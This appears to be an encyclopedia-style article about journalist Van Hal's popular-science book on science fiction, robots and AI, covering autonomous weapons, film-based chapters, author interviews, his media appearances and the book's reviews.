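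This is a fair answer to the idea that a machine will turn evil merely because it is fast, but it is less reassuring about control. Programmers write the rules of traditional software, whereas engineers building a system that learns write a procedure that adjusts a huge set of numbers until the system does well on its training examples. They do not choose each thing the system does, and afterwards they often cannot explain why it gives a particular answer. The best image-recognition programs already worked like this in 2015, and so do today's chatbots.

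By 2023 Van Hal was writing about robots as weapons. In the preface, he counts robots that help old people among the dreams, and autonomous killer robots and deadly ray guns among the dreams that turn into nightmares. He asks whether we should perhaps prepare for such things now. This is consistent with his earlier answer, because if robots do what people program them to do, the danger lies with the people who order the weapons, and laws can apply to those people.

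Van Hal describes Stop Killer Robots as a pressure group of well-known thinkers who use frightening examples from science fiction to argue for legal and ethical limits as soon as possible. But it is a coalition of non-governmental organisations. He may have been thinking of the open letter against autonomous weapons that Stephen Hawking and many AI researchers signed in 2015. Campaigners have used fiction. In the short film *Slaughterbots* (2017), which the AI researcher Stuart Russell helped to make, swarms of tiny drones recognise people's faces and kill them.

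Van Hal also wrote that no killer robots were walking around "yet". That was true of machines like those in *The Terminator*, but weapons that could choose their own targets already existed. Decades ago, Israel developed a drone that circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects. In 2021, UN experts reported that armed drones capable of attacking without a link to an operator had been used in Libya, although they did not establish that one had killed anybody on its own. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, seven months after the book came out. The Assembly requested a report on the subject but did not ban anything.

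The seven chapters on robots and AI take their subjects from well-known films and series. The subjects include a robot that looks just like a human (Ava in *Ex Machina*), the killer robots of *The Terminator*, and the test that detectives in *Blade Runner* use to tell artificial people from real ones by their emotional reactions. The last chapter is about the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence improves itself beyond human control or understanding, as in *Transcendence*.

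Van Hal added interviews with Murray Shanahan and Charles Stross to this part of the book, and both were well chosen for its subject, how science and fiction influence each other. Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, was a scientific adviser on *Ex Machina*. Stross, a British novelist who followed one family through a Singularity in *Accelerando* (2005), helped to make the idea popular but later argued that it was unlikely to happen.

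On 19 June 2023, the Dutch television news programme *Nieuwsuur* aired a contribution by Van Hal about science fiction and AI. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and less than three weeks before the broadcast, hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. AI is not part of Van Hal's usual beat at *de Volkskrant*, so he seems to approach it mainly through science fiction.

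### Reviews and appearances

Van Hal was also on the radio several times in the four weeks before the *Nieuwsuur* item. On 23 May 2023 he talked about the new book on two national stations, NPO Radio 1 and NPO Radio 2. On 7 June he was on BNR Nieuwsradio's programme about digital technology, and the next day he returned to Radio 1 for an hour.

The reviews that Nieuwezijds quotes on its page for Van Hal's book are again all favourable. The *fd.nl* reviewer liked its infectious enthusiasm and knowledge of science and technology. The reviewer for the popular-science site Scientias.nl read it above all as an ode to the creativity of science-fiction authors. Charles van Wettum, himself a science-fiction author, gave it four stars and called it excellent holiday reading, in which you read a short chapter, enjoy yourself and then do something else. The short chapters also limit what the book can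 explain, since the two pages that suffice for the story of *Minority Report* are hardly enough to show why a warp drive needs negative energy.

The reviewer for Fantasize.nl called the book a "timeless" work of reference, then asked when the next edition would appear. The question is more apt than the word "timeless", because the films won't change but any answer to "How close are we?" starts to date as soon as it is written. The sentence about LG's phones had begun to date before the book went on sale.

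According to Hoeksteen Boekhandel, Van Hal used to make video columns for the television programme *Atlas*. When the organisers of the fan convention ErasmusCon announced him as a guest in 2024, they singled out two of his books, *Van lightsaber tot tijdmachine* and, presumably, *Robots, aliens en popcorn*. On his Journa profile he describes himself as a speaker as well as a journalist, and lists "science fiction & science" as his field.
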